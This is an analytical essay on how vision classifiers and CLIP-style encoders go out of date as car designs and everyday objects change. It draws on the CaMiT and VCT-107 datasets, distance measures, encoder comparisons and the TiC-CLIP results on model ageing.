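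Some of the pattern may still come from sample size, because having fewer pictures raises the Fréchet distance. Most classes have fewer pictures from 2019–2020 than from 2007–2008 (dining tables fell from 2,603 to 1,070), and the longest gap always includes 2019–2020. The team doesn't mention equalizing the samples. If they didn't, the distance would grow slightly with the gap even if the pictures hadn't changed.

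The team suggest using the distances to decide which classes need new training pictures. That seems reasonable for setting priorities, but they have not shown that the distances can predict how many points of accuracy a classifier will lose. They compared distances and losses on the same pictures, and did not fit a rule on some classes and test it on others. Computing the distance for chairs also requires recent pictures of chairs, sorted from everything else, and a developer who has those can measure the old classifier's accuracy on them directly. A distance saves work mainly when the labels are too rough for a fair test, as with raw search results, and then some of the measured change may come from wrong labels.

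Leaving the pictures unsorted doesn't solve the problem. When Pégeot and colleagues pooled all the pictures in a topic before computing the distances, the Fréchet distance was no longer smaller for sporting equipment than for household objects, even though classifiers had lost less accuracy on sporting equipment. The Fréchet formula assumes that each set forms one roughly bell-shaped cluster, but a set that mixes bicycles, kites and soccer balls forms several. The Sinkhorn distance doesn't assume this, and its results changed little.

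The kernel distance also lags behind the loss in accuracy when a new design spreads gradually. Suppose a car model has an old design and a new one, and a share p of this year's pictures show the new one. If the classifier gets most old cars right and most new ones wrong, the accuracy loss grows in proportion to p. But the kernel distance between this year's pictures and those from before the redesign grows in proportion to p², because it is in effect a squared difference between averages. When 20% of the pictures show the new design, the accuracy loss has reached 20% of its final value, while the distance has reached only 4%. A developer who waits for a large distance will therefore update the classifier late.

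### Jumps and standstills among cars

CaMiT lets researchers follow a single product, while VCT-107 compares whole topics. Lin and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to compute the kernel distance between every pair of years for each car model. On average, this distance increases with the gap between the years, as in VCT-107, but there are large differences between models.

This distance jumps in 2016 for the C3, at its turning point, and in 2015 for the Volvo XC90, when its second generation appeared. Pictures of the Citroën 2CV and the Porsche 356 hardly change. Citroën stopped making the 2CV in 1990 and Porsche stopped making the 356 in the 1960s, so there were no later redesigns. The Ferrari 599, the Fiat 500 and the Lancia Delta are also among the most stable models.

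The Delta is a surprising member of this group, since Lancia released a completely new version in 2008. Lin and colleagues count it among the cars whose design changed marginally, but a more likely explanation is that Flickr users mostly photograph the older Delta, which is famous from rallying. If so, the variants people photograph are what matter for a classifier, and launch dates would be a poor guide to them.

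The jump in the C3 also supports this. If C3s last about 12 years, a new generation replaces roughly 8% of those on the road each year. By the p² rule, the shift after one year would be less than 1% of the full distance between the two designs, too little to see on a chart. Since the jump is visible, the new car must have taken over a large share of the photographs within a year or so, probably because people like to photograph new cars at motor shows and dealerships.

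Lin and colleagues also tested whether a picture's year affects what a car looks like by training an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on their photographs. They trained one version on captions that gave only the car model and another on captions that also gave the year. They then used each version to generate 30 pictures for every car model and year, and ran classifiers trained on real photographs on the generated pictures. The classifiers recognized 52.1% of the cars from the first version and 54.1% from the second, so on average the year adds a little information beyond the model name.

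The effect was easier to see in car models that changed a lot. Lin and colleagues show pictures of the Ford Taurus and the Dodge Durango from 2007, 2015 and 2023. The generator trained with years reproduced the changes in the real cars, while the original Stable Diffusion produced similar cars whatever year was in the prompt.

### How strong is the case for redesign?

This evidence doesn't prove that redesign causes the loss, because nobody changed an object's design while holding everything else fixed. The closest thing to a control group is the cars whose design stayed the same, such as the 2CV. Cameras improved and Flickr's users changed between 2007 and 2023 for both the 2CV and the C3, but only the C3 shows a jump. Cameras also improve gradually, so they can't easily explain a jump in the same year as a new model. Lions provide a similar comparison in VCT-107, because people photographed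 them with the same new phones they used to photograph laptops.

These controls aren't perfect. Enthusiasts probably photographed the 2CV at classic-car meetings throughout the period, whereas the people who photographed ordinary hatchbacks may have changed. Lin and colleagues also picked out the named models as the most and least changed, so these examples don't show how closely jumps follow redesigns among the other cars.

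Two smaller experiments also count against cameras as the main cause. Pégeot and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on one period at a time while randomly altering the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of its training pictures. This should make a classifier less sensitive to differences in camera colour, but it still lost accuracy on other periods. (The alterations did not imitate changes in sharpness or resolution.)

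Rematas and colleagues sorted 1,088 pictures of six German car models by when the car was made, not when it was photographed. Classifiers trained on cars from the 1970s to the 1990s did worse on cars from the 2000s. A modern photograph of a 1975 Golf counts as old in this test, so a car's design is less closely tied to the camera used. The two are still partly linked because some pictures of old cars are themselves old.

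The most serious doubt is about the embeddings, because a distance reflects only changes that the encoder detects. If DINOv2 ignored the shape of headlights, two generations of a car that differed only in their headlights would have a distance of zero. An encoder can also respond to changes that don't matter for the label. Suppose an embedding had two numbers, one that separated the C3 from the Peugeot 207 and one that measured the picture's sharpness. If a new camera moved every picture by 10 on the second number, the Fréchet distance would be 100, but the classifier would lose no accuracy. A redesign that moved the C3 by 3 on the first number would give a distance of only 9 and might cause many errors.

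Real embeddings contain information about dates. *A Matter of Time* (2025), a study of 37 vision-language models using more than 10,000 dated images, found that this information lies along a curve in the embedding space, and that one can read a timeline from that curve. Some of the distance between two years may therefore reflect a period look that all classes share. The still pictures of the 2CV suggest that this shared part is small in CLIP, at least for cars. It is harder to judge for VCT-107, because the team used the same DINOv2 encoder to select the pictures, classify them and measure the distances.

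The release dates that Lin and colleagues suggest adding to CaMiT would also allow a more direct test of redesign. Comparing photos of first-generation cars taken in 2007 and in 2018 would hold the design fixed and show the effect of cameras, photographers and wear. Comparing first- and third-generation cars photographed in 2018 would show mainly the effect of the redesign. Making both comparisons with several encoders, and measuring accuracy as well as distance, would show how much of the accuracy loss each cause explains.

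## Do large generalist models hold up better than models trained on the domain?

For car photographs from later years, the best in-domain encoder is at least as accurate as the best generalist model, although it was trained on about a thousandth as many pictures. For everyday objects, the generalist models do better.

A classifier can hold up better than another by getting more pictures right in later years, or by losing less accuracy between the year of its training pictures and later years. These often don't go together, because a classifier with low accuracy from the start can't lose much more.

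### Five encoders on the same cars

Lin and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2 in the same static experiment as their in-domain encoder. All five versions below are ViT-B encoders. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies by subtraction and division.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Same-year accuracy (%) | Later-year accuracy (%) | Later-year loss (points) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
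|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 150 million | 32.6 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 77.6 |
| CLIP | 2 billion | 61.5 | 50.8 | 10.7 | 82.6 |
| CLIP with LoRA | 2 billion | 74.0 | 66.3 | 7.7 | 89.6 |
| In-domain MoCo v3 | 1.9 million | 73.0 | 63.9 | 9.1 | 87.5 |
| In-domain MoCo v3 with LoRA | 1.9 million | 76.5 | 67.4 | 9.1 | 88.1 |

DINOv2 loses the fewest accuracy points, but it also keeps the smallest share of its accuracy and misclassifies three out of four cars in later years. CLIP with LoRA keeps the largest share, and the in-domain encoder with LoRA classifies the most cars correctly. Later-year accuracy is the better measure for choosing an encoder for next year's photographs, because it already includes the loss.

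Measuring the loss in points makes weak classifiers look more robust. Suppose that 6% of the later test pictures, the upper estimate for CaMiT, show cars from emerging classes, which the head has no name for. Every head then loses 6% of its accuracy, whatever the encoder. The in-domain encoder, which starts at 73.0%, therefore loses 4.4 points, while DINOv2 loses only 2.0. This 2.4-point difference is larger than the gap between their total losses, so DINOv2 would have lost more on cars that the heads do know. The pattern is similar for school portraits, where the most accurate models that Holzinger and Colletti tested lost nearly 14 points and the weakest lost 7.1.

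The share of accuracy kept has the opposite weakness, because a classifier that falls from 98% to 96% keeps nearly all of its accuracy but makes twice as many errors. Measured by the increase in errors in later years, DINOv2 again looks best (11% more) and the in-domain encoder with LoRA looks worst (39% more).

The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, are a measure that treats right and wrong answers alike. The in-domain encoder's odds fall by about a third, from 2.7 (73.0 to 27.0) in the same year to 1.8 in later years. For all five versions, the odds fall by between 30% and 37%, even though same-year accuracy ranges from 33% to 77%. The choice of encoder therefore seems to affect how accurate a car classifier is much more than how quickly it goes out of date.

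LoRA adaptation of CLIP is a partial exception. It raised same-year accuracy by 12.5 points and later-year accuracy by 15.5, so it also reduced the drop between them by 3 points, even though its labels came only from 2007. CLIP probably learned from these labels which details distinguish one car model from another, such as the shape of a grille or a window line, and many of those details still matter ten years later. The in-domain encoder gained only 3.5 points in both cases, presumably because it had already learned much of this during pretraining.

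### What the encoders learned from

DINOv2's poor result is surprising because its training set included many cars. To assemble the set's 142 million images, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) started with several curated datasets and retrieved the most similar images from a pool of 1.2 billion web images. One of the curated datasets was Stanford Cars, which accounts for a million images in the final collection. Even if some of these don't show cars, DINOv2 may have trained on about half as many car pictures as the in-domain encoder.

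But those million images are only 0.7% of the collection. DINOv2 trains an encoder to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. When the other images show landmarks, food and animals, the encoder can do this well without capturing much detail about headlights. MoCo v3 trained on car crops has a harder task, because it must distinguish each crop from thousands of other cars, and the details that differ between car models help with that.

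The version of CLIP in these experiments was trained on the English part of *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), 2.32 billion images paired with their alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image. Schuhmann's team used an earlier CLIP model to score how well each text matched its image, and discarded the poor matches. If only one image in a thousand shows a car, the training set still has 2.3 million images of cars. Many of these probably come from dealers and car magazines, whose alt-text tends to name the car's model.

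Lin and colleagues attribute CLIP's lead over DINOv2 to its larger training set and its training on captions, but their experiment can't separate the two because CLIP had both. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions limit what an encoder can learn, since a caption only approximates what is in the picture. That may be true for many tasks, but in this one the caption often contains the answer.

Which approach takes less computing depends on whether CLIP's original training is counted. In their abstract, Lin and colleagues call in-domain pretraining the more resource-efficient solution. This is correct if the comparison includes training CLIP from scratch, which takes far more computing than training the in-domain encoder. But a company can download CLIP for free and only has to adapt it, which takes less computing than training an in-domain encoder. Lin and colleagues point out in the appendix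 that adapted CLIP reaches about the same accuracy after a short round of training on the 2007 labels, whereas the in-domain encoder needs full pretraining on 1.9 million crops.

### Are adapted CLIP and the adapted in-domain encoder equally good?

Lin and colleagues compared each pair of encoders with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They subtracted one encoder's 17 × 17 year matrix from the other's, which gave 289 differences. The test ranks the differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to 289 for the largest, then adds up the ranks of the differences that favour each encoder. The ranks total 41,905, so each encoder would get about 20,950 if neither were better.

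The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce sums at least as unequal as those observed. It was 0.63 for CLIP with LoRA and the in-domain encoder with LoRA, which corresponds to sums of roughly 21,600 and 20,300. It was below 0.01 for every other pair of encoders.

The test found no consistent winner across the whole matrix (p = 0.63), but the averages suggest that the two encoders aren't equally good. The in-domain encoder leads by 2.5 points in the same year and by 1.1 points on later years, but trails by 0.7 points on earlier years (63.2% against 63.9%). The lead on later years and the deficit on earlier years largely cancel out in the test, because each covers 136 cells of the matrix, while the same-year results cover only 17. A company that wants to classify new photographs doesn't need the results for earlier years, and a test without them might give a different answer.

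The same-year lead is also too large to be explained by the random selection of test crops. Same-year accuracy counts each of the 94,000 test crops once, so random selection should shift the difference between two encoders by a few tenths of a point, or somewhat more because many crops come from the same photographers.

The test also assumes that the 289 differences are independent, but all 17 cells in a row share a head, and all 17 cells in a column share their test pictures. If the pictures from 2014 happen to suit CLIP, they count in its favour 17 times. This makes the p-values for the other pairs too small, though some of those gaps are so wide that it hardly matters (without adaptation, the in-domain encoder leads CLIP by 11.5 points in the same year). Correcting for the overlap wouldn't make the p-value of 0.63 significant, because the correction would usually raise it.

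Repeating the pretraining would be more informative than a better statistical test, because every cell in the comparison depends on the same CLIP encoder and the same in-domain encoder. If Lin's team retrained the in-domain encoder from different random weights, or on another 1.9 million crops, it might score a point higher or lower in every cell. The size of that variation cannot be calculated from the existing 289 cells. The p-value therefore applies to these two encoders and is only weak evidence about generalist and in-domain pretraining as methods.

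It also doesn't show which encoder loses less accuracy over time, because the test compares the encoders' accuracy within each cell, not the drop from one cell to another. A very small p-value wouldn't mean that the difference was large, either. If one encoder were better by a tenth of a point in all 289 cells, the p-value would be extremely small, even though no user would notice the difference.

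### The opposite result for everyday objects

Generalist models did better on VCT-107. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* compares three ways of training a classifier on a single period. The first is a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained from scratch on that period's labelled pictures. The second is the same network pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet with about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The third is a frozen DINOv2 encoder with a linear probe.

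Accuracy varied most between periods for the network trained from scratch and least for DINOv2. The pretrained ResNet-18 was in between. It has the same design as the network trained from scratch, so this is good evidence that pretraining helps. DINOv2's advantage over both is harder to interpret because it is also a larger network of a different type.

The VCT-107 team therefore compared encoders of similar size, using linear probes and 200 pictures per class. The largest accuracy loss for any pair of training and test periods was 9.0% for a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-1k, 7.2% for DINOv2 and 5.5% for CLIP. Pretraining the ViT on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million pictures, reduced its largest loss to 6.7%.

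Each of these figures comes from the worst of 20 pairs of periods, so it depends more on chance than an average would. With 8,560 test pictures per period and accuracies around 90%, chance alone can easily shift a score by 0.3 points. Another sample of pictures could therefore reverse the order of DINOv2 and ImageNet-21k, but the gap between 9.0% and 5.5% is probably real.

The team conclude from the two ImageNet results that the smaller version has too few pictures, and that training with labels is not the problem. This seems right but incomplete, because ImageNet-21k also has about twenty times as many classes, so variety may matter as much as quantity. The number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 learned from ten times as many as ImageNet-21k contains and did no better on this measure.

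The team recommend self-supervised pretraining, in which an encoder learns from images without labels or captions, because DINOv2, which is trained this way, was more accurate than CLIP. But CLIP lost less accuracy, so the recommendation depends on whether "holding up" means being more accurate or losing less accuracy. On cars, CLIP was about twice as accurate as DINOv2 but lost more points. In both datasets, the more accurate of the two models had the larger drop.

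A smaller accuracy loss over time doesn't always mean a better classifier. In another experiment, the team cut the training set for the linear probe on DINOv2 from 200 pictures per class to 20, and the average accuracy loss on other periods fell from 3.8% to 2.0%. But the smaller training set lowered accuracy by 5.2% on the training period and by 3.3% on the others, so the loss shrank only because accuracy fell more on the training period. The team sees the smaller loss as a sign that strong pretraining copes well with the passage of time. However, the encoder was the same in both cases, so the size of the loss depends partly on the head and its training data.

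### Why the two datasets disagree

Lin and colleagues say their result conflicts with the one from VCT-107. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because "in-domain training" means something different in each study.

On VCT-107, training on the domain means training a ResNet-18 from scratch, with labels, on about 180,000 pictures from a single period. On CaMiT, it means pretraining a much larger network, without labels, on ten times as many pictures of one kind of object. Labels let a network take shortcuts. If most laptops in the 2007–2008 pictures are thick and black, a network that only has to separate laptops from 106 other classes can rely on thickness and color, and will fail when laptops become thin and silver. An encoder that has to tell every crop from every other crop probably needs more varied features, and some of those are likely to stay useful.

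The 107 classes, which include lions, laptops and skyscrapers, are also too varied to be much of a domain. They are more like a small version of the collections that generalist models learn from, so an encoder trained on them has fewer training pictures than DINOv2 or CLIP and gains no special knowledge that those models lack. An encoder trained on cars, by contrast, can use its whole capacity on differences between cars that a generalist model has little reason to represent.

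This is closely connected with how similar the classes are. Telling a car from a tram takes only broad features, which any large and varied collection will teach, while telling a C3 from a Peugeot 207 takes fine details that matter for almost nothing else. To check whether class similarity is the main reason for the disagreement, researchers could group CaMiT's 190 car models into a few body types, such as hatchbacks and sports cars, and run the same encoders again. If DINOv2 caught up with the in-domain encoder, the similarity of car models would explain most of its poor result. If it stayed far behind, the better explanation would be that it represents cars badly in general.

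Nobody has pretrained a MoCo v3 encoder on a million or more unlabelled Flickr pictures of everyday things from 2007 and 2008 and tested it on VCT-107. The team collected nearly 11 million pictures in all, so there are probably enough from those years. The VCT-107 results so far show that a large pretrained encoder beats a small network trained from scratch, but not whether it beats in-domain pretraining.

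### The head may hide what an encoder knows

All the car results above depend on the NCM head, which can make a good encoder look bad. Suppose an embedding had two numbers, and the head used ordinary distance. The first number depends on the camera angle and ranges from −10 to 10 for every car. The second is 0 for all C3s and 2 for all Peugeot 207s. Both classes should average 0 on the first number, but by chance the C3s average 1 and the Peugeots average −1. A Peugeot photographed from an unusual angle has the embedding (9, 2). It is 8.2 from the C3 average at (1, 0) and 10 from the Peugeot average at (−1, 2), so the head classifies it as a C3. A linear probe could classify every picture correctly by learning to ignore the first number.

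Something similar probably happens with DINOv2. When Lin and colleagues replaced a running-average version of NCM with their best head, DINOv2's overall accuracy on cars rose from 31.9% to 70.8%. On VCT-107, a similar change raised it only from 92.6% to 94.8%. DINOv2's embeddings therefore contain much information about car models, but in a form that simple averages don't capture. This weakens any claim that DINOv2 is unsuited to cars.

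DINOv2 is also the only encoder in the table without an adapted version. Lin and colleagues tried to adapt it with LoRA, but training was unstable even after they varied the learning rate, the rank and the number of pictures per training step. They suggest that its embeddings may be too far from the boundaries between car models for such a light method to work. Full fine-tuning might have worked, so the table probably understates how well DINOv2 could perform once adapted.

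The NCM head doesn't seem to have put CLIP at a disadvantage against the in-domain encoder. When both used the same stronger head, the adapted in-domain encoder led adapted CLIP by 7.5 points in overall accuracy, compared with 0.4 points under NCM.

### CLIP had already learned from newer cars

CLIP's training data are much more recent than the in-domain encoder's, which end in 2007. Schuhmann and colleagues filtered their collection between September 2021 and January 2022, so it can contain pictures from 15 of the 17 test years, all but 2022 and 2023. They note that nobody can know for certain how far back it reaches. CLIP has probably learned from many captioned pictures of the third-generation C3, a car that didn't exist in 2007. The collection may even include some of the Flickr photographs in the test set.

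Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may inflate CLIP's accuracy on recent years. The in-domain encoder's training data ends in 2007 and CLIP's ends in about 2021, so the comparison provides little evidence about which model would go out of date faster if both had the same cutoff. The in-domain encoder's result is also more impressive because it matched or beat CLIP with data about 14 years older.

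Recent pretraining data can't be decisive on their own, though. DINOv2, which Oquab and colleagues published in 2023, used undated web images, many of which must have been recent, but it still had the lowest accuracy on cars. The ImageNet results on VCT-107 also count against a strong effect. The pictures in ImageNet-21k are more than a decade old, yet the largest loss for the encoder trained on them was slightly smaller than DINOv2's.

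The obvious remedy would be to train CLIP on pictures from before 2007, but Lin and colleagues consider that infeasible because there isn't enough data or computing power. It would be easier to bring the in-domain encoder up to date. CaMiT has enough unlabelled crops to pretrain an encoder on cars up to 2021 and then compare it with CLIP on equal terms. A cheaper check would use only the test pictures from 2022 and 2023, which are too new to be in CLIP's training data. If CLIP did noticeably worse against the in-domain encoder on those two years than on 2020 and 2021, the overlap had been helping it. (The TiC-CLIP project trained versions of CLIP on web images up to different years, which allows a more direct test of how such models age.)

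### Did the selection of pictures favour the in-domain encoder?

CaMiT's agreement rule may have favoured the in-domain encoder, because two of the four labelling models were also built on MoCo v3. Lin's team left these two out of the experiments to keep the comparison fair, but crops that the two models couldn't classify correctly had already been removed from the test set. Another MoCo v3 encoder trained on similar crops would probably have misclassified many of the same ones, while CLIP and DINOv2 might have done better on them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling process could bias the dataset, but they didn't test for this particular bias, so it remains an inference from their procedure.

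The crop counts limit how much the MoCo-based models' votes could have skewed the comparison. Qwen and GPT-4o, the other two labelling models, agreed on 963,000 crops, and 849,000 remained after the MoCo-based models had voted, so the extra votes removed at most 12%. Without adaptation, the in-domain encoder leads CLIP by 11.5 points in the same year. For the removed crops to cancel that lead, the encoder would have to score about 86 points lower than CLIP on them, which isn't credible. The adapted in-domain encoder's lead over adapted CLIP is much less certain, because a deficit of 19 points on the removed crops would cancel it in the same year, and 8 points would be enough on later years.

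The test set could also be biased in CLIP's favour. Qwen and GPT-4o learned from pictures together with text, as CLIP did, and their disagreements removed far more crops than the MoCo-based models did. They may have tended to agree on the cars that CLIP also finds easy, which would leave too many of those cars in the test set.

VCT-107 has a similar problem, because its team used DINOv2 embeddings to group the pictures before people checked them. Clusters that mixed several things were less likely to pass the check, so the remaining pictures may be ones that DINOv2 groups well. On each dataset, an encoder related to the selection procedure was among the most accurate.

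The format of the pictures may also have helped the in-domain encoder. It learned from crops of single cars, some only 64 pixels wide, that the same detection program had cut out of Flickr photographs. CLIP and DINOv2 learned mostly from whole web images, where a car may be one object among many. Some of the 12.5 points that CLIP gained from LoRA may therefore come from adapting to small, tight crops rather than from learning about cars.

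A new test set labelled by people would remove the doubt about selection. It would need a random sample of crops drawn before the agreement rule is applied, so that it includes crops the four models disagreed on. Lin's annotators spent 56.1 hours on all their checks, so labelling a few thousand crops by hand should be feasible, although naming a car takes longer than confirming a name a model has suggested.

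## Do generalist models go out of date themselves?

Generalist models go out of date too, though how fast depends on the task. OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, was noticeably worse than newer CLIP models at matching pictures with captions from 2021 and 2022. On broad everyday classes, it fell behind by only about 1%. There seems to be no published controlled test of how well current models recognize products and cars that appeared after their training data ends.

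### Why a model trained on billions of images has a last date

A web-scale dataset copies part of the web up to a certain date. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, none newer than 2020, so it can't have learned the name or look of a car launched in 2022. Retraining such a model every month would take too much computing. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, mention a large CLIP model that took 240,000 GPU hours to train, or about a month on 400 processors.

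The last date in the training data also makes a model look more current than it is. People keep posting pictures of a new car for years after its launch, so a model whose data end three months after the launch was trained on few of them. *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?* (Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model needs exponentially more examples of a concept for steady gains in accuracy. If each tenfold increase in pictures added 15 points, a car with 100 captioned pictures in the training data would score 30 points lower than a similar car with 10,000, even though both were on sale before the data ended.

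Filtering can make the training data even older. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to discard images with poorly matched captions, as Schuhmann's team did for LAION-5B. If that model can't recognize a new object, it may give a correct caption a low score. In preliminary work, Garg and colleagues found that a popular filter based on CLIP scores kept a larger share of old image-caption pairs than of new ones, and that models trained on the filtered data did worse on material from 2021 and 2022. Models trained on LAION-5B may therefore be less accurate on pictures from its last years than its date range suggests.

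As with the year matrix, a test has to separate a model's age from the difficulty of newer material. It can do this by comparing an older and a newer model on material from before and after the older model's cutoff. If S(m, t) is the score of model m on material from period t, then

Loss from age = [S(old, early) − S(old, late)] − [S(new, early) − S(new, late)]

In an invented example, the older model's accuracy falls from 60% on early pictures to 50% on late ones, and the newer model's falls from 63% to 61%. The late pictures are 2 points harder for the newer model, so 8 of the older model's 10 lost points come from its age. The newer model's 3-point lead on the early pictures doesn't affect this result, because the calculation compares only the two drops.

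### OpenAI's CLIP on material from 2021 and 2022

Garg's team built a test of this kind from 12.7 billion image–caption pairs in Common Crawl, an archive that has copied large parts of the web about once a month since 2014. They dated each pair by the first copy that contained it. For 10,000 Flickr pictures, they compared these dates with the real upload dates and found a clear correlation. But a photograph taken in 2012 that first appeared online in 2021 is dated 2021, so the test probably understates the loss from age, as wrong dates would in CaMiT.

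The main task was zero-shot retrieval, in which a model matches images with captions without training on the task. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. The team drew 4,000 pairs from a single year and computed the similarity between every image and every caption. A model scores a point for each image whose own caption has the highest similarity of the 4,000. The team also ran the test from caption to image. Random guessing would succeed once in 4,000 tries on average.

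Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with models from OpenCLIP, an open collection whose training data reach up to 2022. The OpenAI models did clearly worse on data from 2021–2022 than on data from 2014–2016, while the OpenCLIP models kept their accuracy. The gap between the two groups was about 8% on the newest data.

The usual robustness tests did not show this gap. They measure how much accuracy a model keeps on variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or newly collected photographs of the same classes, and OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust on them than the newer models. But the variants use ImageNet's old list of classes and mostly date from around 2020 or earlier, so a high score on them is no evidence of how well a model handles anything that appeared later.

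The OpenCLIP models might have had an unfair advantage because their training data also came from Common Crawl and could have included some of the test pairs. Garg's team checked this by training new models on data without those pairs, and the pattern stayed the same. OpenAI's training data may also have come from different kinds of websites, but that should hurt its models as much on early material as on late material. So the evidence that OpenAI's models had aged is fairly good. But those models were released in 2021, and the size of the gap is weak evidence of how fast current models age.

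### Why retrieval ages faster than classification

The captions in a retrieval test contain whatever people were writing about that year, including new products, events and words. The classification test that Garg and colleagues built uses the same ImageNet classes every year, so it measures only whether familiar things have become harder to recognize. They selected image-caption pairs whose caption contained exactly one class name and was close in meaning to that class's definition.

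The gap between the OpenAI and OpenCLIP models averaged about 1% over all classes, but for motor vehicles it was about 4% according to the main text and 7% according to the appendix. Either figure agrees with the finding from VCT-107 that manufactured things change most. ImageNet's vehicle classes, such as minivan and pickup, are broad, so the gap would probably be wider if the classes were specific makes and models.

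The retrieval gap also varied by subject. It widened for captions that mention COVID-19 and was small for pictures from Flickr. Every caption in the COVID set contains the word "covid", so a model can't find the right caption from that word alone. It also has to distinguish a test centre from a vaccination queue, and training data that end in 2020 contain few pictures of either.

The small gap on Flickr is compatible with the nine-point loss on CaMiT, which also comes from Flickr, because the tasks are very different. A model hardly needs to identify the car in a picture to pick out its caption from thousands of captions about subjects like beaches and birthdays.

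Garg's team also trained CLIP models, adding one year of data at a time from 2016 to 2022, and tested them on data from different years. At the second-largest scale, retrieval scores fell from 57.3% on data from the last year of their training data to 41.2% on data from later years. Classification scores fell from 38.3% to 34.4% over all classes, and from 56.6% to 50.9% for motor vehicles. The drops were smaller for the largest models, but retrieval still had the largest drop.

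Part of each loss comes from how the matrix's cells are averaged. The 2016 model contributes six later-year cells and the 2021 model only one, so the average gives more weight to the early models, which had less data and less training. But every test used the same models, so weak early models can't easily explain why retrieval lost 16.1 points and classification only 3.9.

### How much CLIP depends on similar training pictures

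Researchers originally hoped that varied training data would teach models like CLIP to handle kinds of pictures they had never seen. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this for drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects. CLIP does well on such pictures, but its training data contain millions of them.

The team started with a version of the LAION collection that has about 200 million images, with near-duplicates removed. They labelled 19,000 by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They set the classifiers' confidence threshold high enough that about 98% of the accepted images would be correct. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from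 the test sets.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large training sets, with these results on the cleaned tests:

| Training set of about 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the original collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

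Without renditions in its training data, CLIP kept less than half of its accuracy on them. That fraction was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs would probably not close the gap. An earlier study had removed training images that closely resembled test images and found that CLIP still generalized well. Mayilvahanan's team showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so removing the near-copies had left other pictures of the same kind in the training data.

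If the same holds for time, CLIP does well on recent objects mostly because its training data included them, and it will do worse on objects that appear later. This is an inference from results on style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other kinds of change, but they didn't test dates.

The loss may be smaller than in the rendition experiment, because a 2026 hatchback looks much more like a 2020 hatchback than a pencil sketch looks like a photograph, so the image encoder should handle the change better. But it may also be larger, because the CLIP models in that experiment had learned the name of every object from photographs, while a model may have learned neither the name nor the appearance of a new car.

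In the same experiment, models that had already learned from many photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. If the same holds for new objects, a model that already recognizes thousands of cars might be updated to recognize a new one with relatively few pictures.

### Can one picture per class reveal the gap?

Vorster's team developed a way to estimate how well a CLIP model will perform in a field, for people who can't afford a labelled test set. It requires one labelled picture per class. GPT-5-Nano, a multimodal model, writes a true caption for the picture, and a language model adds five false ones that describe similar things. The CLIP model then scores the picture against these six captions and six short ones, such as "a photo of" followed by a class name. If its scores for the true captions are barely higher than those for the false ones, it probably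 can't distinguish the classes.

A linear regression turns these twelve scores into an estimate of accuracy. The team fitted it on eleven datasets for which they knew the accuracy, and tried it on five others:

| Dataset | Measured accuracy (%) | Estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| African Food | 38.2 | 41.2 |
| Beans (leaf diseases) | 39.8 | 26.1 |
| Caltech101 | 89.3 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 76.4 |
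| Food-101 | 83.8 | 74.4 |

The correlation between estimate and measurement is 0.96, but any method that separates the hard datasets from the easy ones would have a high correlation, because two datasets are near 40% and three are above 80%. The typical error of 10.4 points is more informative. The estimates are accurate enough to show that CLIP is a poor choice for African dishes, but not to detect a loss of the size that Garg and colleagues found. All the results come from a single CLIP model.

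The probe cannot currently flag an individual new object because it estimates average accuracy for a whole dataset. One unfamiliar car among CaMiT's 190 can lower that average by at most about half a percentage point. A developer could compare the probe's estimate for a set of, say, 30 new cars with its estimate for 30 similar older cars, but nobody seems to have tried this.

A direct test might work just as well. The developer could have CLIP classify the same 30 pictures and count the right answers. The typical error from chance would be at most about 9 percentage points, or 3 with ten pictures per car. The probe's advantage over this test is therefore greatest for datasets with very few classes, such as African Food, which has six.

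### Tests on objects newer than the model

When a current vision-language model names a new car correctly, its training data may have included pictures of the car with its name. The model may also have been trained on text about the car and inferred the name from a badge or slogan in the picture, or it may have searched the web for the picture. These abilities can go out of date at different rates, because many such models combine an image encoder and a language model that different teams trained on data from different years.

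A model that has learned an object's name and its appearance separately may still fail to name it in a picture. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) joined an image encoder trained without text to a language model. From the data used to connect the two, they removed all examples of certain objects that both parts had already learned, such as pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. The combined model, with about 7 billion weights, named the withheld objects in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when its training included them. A language model that has only read about a new car is therefore unlikely to recognize it in a photograph. However, the team deliberately withheld objects that were not new, so the experiment does not measure ageing.

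Tests with real products often call a product "novel" for reasons unrelated to its age. In *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025), Gemini found 52% and GPT-4 55% of 500 products that were missing from the class list of YOLOv8, a conventional object detector. YOLOv8 found none. Half of the products had a great many pictures online, such as AirPods, and on these the two models reached 79% and 82%, which implies about 26% and 28% on the other half. If the number of pictures online explains this difference, a model will recognize a product launched just before its training cutoff about as poorly as an obscure one.

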